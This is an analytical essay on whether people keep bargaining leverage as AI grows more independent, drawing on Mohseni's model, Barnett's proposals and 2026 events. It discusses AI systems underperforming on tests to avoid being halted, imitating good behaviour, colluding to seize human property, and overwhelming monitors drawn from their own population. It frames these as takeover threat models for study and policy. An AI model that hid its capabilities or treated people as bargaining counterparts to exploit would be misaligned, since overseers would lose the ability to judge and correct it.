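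| Independence | Output without people | Output if it leaves people 0.3 | Does it gain from a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | Yes |
| 0.69 | 69 | 70 | Barely |
| 0.8 | 80 | 70 | No |
| 1 | 100 | 70 | No |

A more capable AI would make the same choices, because capability multiplies both columns by the same factor. An AI with an independence of 0.8 would not settle on a smaller share either. People would be content with slightly more than 0.2, but below 0.3 human work breaks down and the AI gets nothing in return.

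Once the AI is fully independent, people can protect themselves only by being able to harm it. Leaving them a fifth of the resources reduces its output by a fifth, so they must be able to destroy more than that if talks fail. This becomes harder as the AI's output grows. Being able to destroy 25 units gives people enough leverage when the AI can produce 100, but when it can produce 1,000, the same threat can secure them a share of at most 2.5%.

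At intermediate levels the two kinds of leverage add up. With an independence of 0.8, people are 0.1 short of the 0.3 they need, and a credible threat to destroy slightly more than a tenth of the AI's output would make up the difference. Mohseni does not count this as mutual benefit, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

### When a good deal is possible but not certain

In this example, an independence below 0.7 is enough to secure a good deal for people, because keeping them at work takes a larger share of resources than they need to be as well off as before. But suppose human work takes only 0.05 of resources, and people would lose half of their former well-being if talks broke down. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could then push them down to about half of what they had before AI, even if it depended on them completely, because it has to offer them only slightly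 more than they would get without an agreement.

Mohseni tested more than 16,000 combinations of values. A deal good for both sides existed in 62 percent of them, but people got one from an AI that didn't care about them in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

People also lose leverage if they can replace one another. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. In one of Mohseni's computed cases, the 5 percent of the population that controls the AI's computing supply stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to be well aligned at a much lower level of independence. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, which seems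 realistic. European allies had a similar weakness, since Belgium took in NATO's headquarters when France expelled them.

The conclusion that people will lose their leverage depends on Mohseni's explicit assumptions that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable and that people's ability to hurt it does not keep pace with its output. The first assumption would very likely hold if robots could build and run the whole supply chain for computing, but if new jobs for people kept appearing, the AI might never become fully independent. Most of the results also treat humanity and AI as single bargainers, although neither is one.

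In a different model, AI systems' dependence on people gives more reason for hope. The Victorian writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines might treat people kindly because machines could not exist without people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds this partly right, because good behaviour spreads if AI systems sometimes fail and people preferentially restore the well-behaved ones. Dependence does not help if people restore all systems alike, and it helps less when AI systems can restore themselves. People would also have to tell good behaviour from a convincing imitation, and Mohseni, as well as Bengio and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt that they always could.

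### An AI that leaves people alone

Matthew Barnett, who disagrees with much of the outlook of *The Closing Window*, thinks an independent AI would have less reason to harm people. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts. A system of roughly human ability that wanted only to make paperclips would then do better buying them than stealing them, since theft could get it shut down.

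In the comments on the post, Barnett extends this to much stronger systems. He compares humans to hunter-gatherers, who almost never obstruct anyone's plans today. If hunter-gatherers ran the major governments, others might have reason to fight them. He argues that as people lose power, harming them becomes easier but also less useful.

Hunter-gatherers are an awkward example, because farmers and states took most of their land, usually without fearing them. Barnett considers a similar objection about wild animals, which people kill by clearing forests. He answers that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and trade. He adds that AI systems might protect weaker parties because each system could someday be weaker itself, and that people might enhance their own abilities to keep up. A critic in the same discussion replies that AI systems with no concern for people could agree among themselves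 to take what people own, and that a bargain made under that threat would be extortion.

Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people would keep what they had if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. But the AI could hurt them without attacking, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. The disagreement depends largely on whether an AI's aims would have a natural limit. An AI that wanted a fixed number of paperclips would soon have enough, but if it wanted as many as possible, it could always use more land.

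Another problem with the legal rights Barnett describes is that they give an AI a reason to keep trading only while trade is worth more to it than taking what it wants. After that, holding the AI to the law would require an enforcer stronger than the AI, and people would have to trust that enforcer.

### How far the postwar comparison holds

| Feature | Western Europe and the United States | People and AI |
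|---|---|---|
| Common enemy | The Soviet Union made American protection valuable | Rival states make each government want stronger AI, but no enemy threatens everyone |
| Distance | An ocean away, with no designs on Western European land | Already inside offices and homes, and in need of land and energy |
| Rival suppliers | One, which most governments feared | Several, at least for now |
| Copying | Nobody could copy an American division | Anyone with a model's weights can copy it |
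| Exit | A year's notice under the treaty, and France removed American troops in about that time | Easy for one user, hard for a whole economy |

Rivalry between states could keep governments attached to AI, much as fear of the Soviet Union kept Western Europe attached to the United States, because a government that slows its own AI development risks falling behind. But a dangerous AI would threaten the rival state's people too, so Washington and Beijing could combine against it, as Churchill and Stalin did against Hitler. Peter Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

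AI's lack of distance makes it more worrying, but might also provoke resistance earlier. When the United States wanted territory in Greenland, it met European soldiers there. Similarly, people may put up with an AI service for years and still object when its data centres raise their electricity bills.

Copying makes AI much harder to expel than an army. Peter Barnett explains that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a government ordered a company to delete a model, other governments would have no reliable way to confirm that every copy was gone. Easy copying also helps customers, because those who can run their own copy depend less on a single supplier.

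Giving up AI is also harder than leaving an alliance. France could leave NATO's military command safely because its neighbours stayed, but a company that gives up AI while its competitors keep using it may lose its customers. Firms and countries would therefore have to give it up together, which requires the sort of coordination that Western Europe never managed against the United States.

### How people resist AI now

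A school or a company can refuse to use AI, and a government can regulate how others use it, but neither amounts to balancing against an AI system or whoever controls it. Today there is plenty of refusal and regulation but very little balancing.

In early September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI. According to The EDU Ledger's *Why Schools Are Rolling Back AI Access*, New York's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade and allows some monitored use in high schools. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, traces both bans to parents' concern about technology in schools, and says they are very hard to carry out because so many digital tools now include AI. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) cites some studies in which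 AI tutors improved learning and others that linked AI help with essays to weaker critical thinking.

A district that bans AI is refusing it and also regulating its pupils' use of it. Nobody adopted the bans to stop AI from becoming dominant, but they could help with that, because children who learn to write without AI will find it easier to do without it later. But a one-year moratorium is too short to improve anyone's skills much, and it is already hard to keep AI out of a classroom.

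The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic involved much harsher measures. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic demanded assurances that the government would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government rejected any restrictions. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*).

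The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, as the company explained in its appeal (Anthropic, 2026). A federal court in California provisionally blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that it violated the company's right to free speech, as Mealey's reported in *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That ruling still stood in mid-November.

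The order to stop using Claude was a customer refusing a product, while the designations were closer to punishment. The court's reasoning resembles a weaker ally's fear of depending on a stronger one, since a company that can alter a model can also make it less useful to the army. But if this was balancing, the government was balancing against a company, and it wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI. It could also do without one supplier, because the Pentagon had made awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI as well.

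Regulation mostly targets harmful uses. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that the European Union's AI Act sorts systems by the risk of each application, which they think leaves too little scrutiny of who controls the underlying technology. The closest thing to balancing is between states. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to keep them from its adversaries, and Europe is building computing centres to depend less on American companies. The export controls may slow China down, but the computing centres will add to the world's supply of AI.

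The lack of balancing against AI only weakly supports the argument, because no AI system is dominant yet. The evidence would be stronger if people lost a serious dispute with an AI system and still did not combine against it.

### Competing AIs

If several AI systems compete, people might play them off against each other. In Mohseni's model, two AI systems bidding for human help raise their offers until the winner gains nothing, so people can get a share of up to 1 − θ. If the AI systems' independence (θ) is 0.6, that share is 0.4, twice what people need in the earlier example. If it is 0.9, the share is at most 0.1, and more bidders would not raise it. Competition improves the offers only as long as the AI systems have a use for human help. Copies of the same model might also act as one bidder.

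Some AI systems could monitor others. Suppose well-behaved systems leave people 20 percent of what they control and badly behaved ones leave nothing. The bad ones keep more, so they grow faster unless someone punishes them. If monitors catch 80 percent of the bad systems and take half of what those systems hold, the expected loss is 40 percent. That is more than the 20 percent the well-behaved systems give up, so the bad systems die out.

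But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, detection gets worse as bad systems spread. With these numbers, bad systems take over once they make up more than half of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Competition works best as a safeguard while most systems are still trustworthy and people can check the monitors themselves.

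### Alignment

An AI that cared enough about people would treat them well even if it did not need them. In Mohseni's model alignment runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the AI values only its own goal and 1 means that it values only people's well-being. For a fully independent AI, the alignment needed to keep people as well off as before AI is at least

κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

where 0.63 is people's well-being before AI. If people need a fifth of resources, this comes to 0.76 for a capability of 10, 0.97 for 100 and 0.997 for 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units, but they approach 1 in any units if the AI's use for resources grows without limit.

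Developers might avoid this by building systems whose goals are easy to satisfy. Among the combinations in which the AI was very independent and strong and people would lose a lot in a conflict, Mohseni found that the typical alignment required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it didn't. An alignment of 0.51 is still demanding, but it leaves some room for error.

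Bengio and colleagues would rather not build an AI that could dominate anyone. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for help with medicine and research, and to check the actions of more autonomous systems. If it worked, they could have many of the services they want without inviting an AI into power. But they might not be satisfied with it, since millions of people have signed up for agents that act on their behalf. Bengio and colleagues also admit that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next.

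### Early limits

Peter Barnett's proposal directly addresses the problem of dependence. Governments would prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of computing, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another's compliance. People could keep using existing systems that were not catastrophically dangerous. Voters would therefore lose future improvements but keep the services they already relied on, which should make the limits much easier to accept.

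Barnett does not ask governments to impose all this now. They could start by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor how chips are used. Some of the opportunity is already disappearing as chips spread and training methods need less computing. Barnett warns that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so a government that waits for clear evidence may wait too long.

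Mohseni agrees that people should act while they still have leverage, but warns that if governments halt any AI that looks highly capable, every capable AI that would rather continue has a reason to underperform in tests. This applies to well-meaning systems too, so hidden ability would not prove bad intentions. Barnett wants governments to track AI capabilities, which seems sensible, but the incentive to underperform suggests that they should also track what AI still needs people for. A system would find it harder to disguise its dependence on people to build its chips and run its power stations.

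In Mohseni's model, people who get a good deal from AI are sometimes more likely to halt its development. The model has a first period, when people can still stop AI development, and a second, when AI is stronger. In one example, people halt development at a loss to both sides in 65 percent of cases if the AI is wholly unaligned, and in 86 percent if its alignment is 0.8. The moderately aligned AI treats them so well at first that they have more to lose later. Above an alignment of 0.998, they never need to halt development.

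This result assumes that people know how the AI will treat them once it is stronger. People who know only how well it treats them today would have little reason to stop, and the better it treats them, the less reason they would have.
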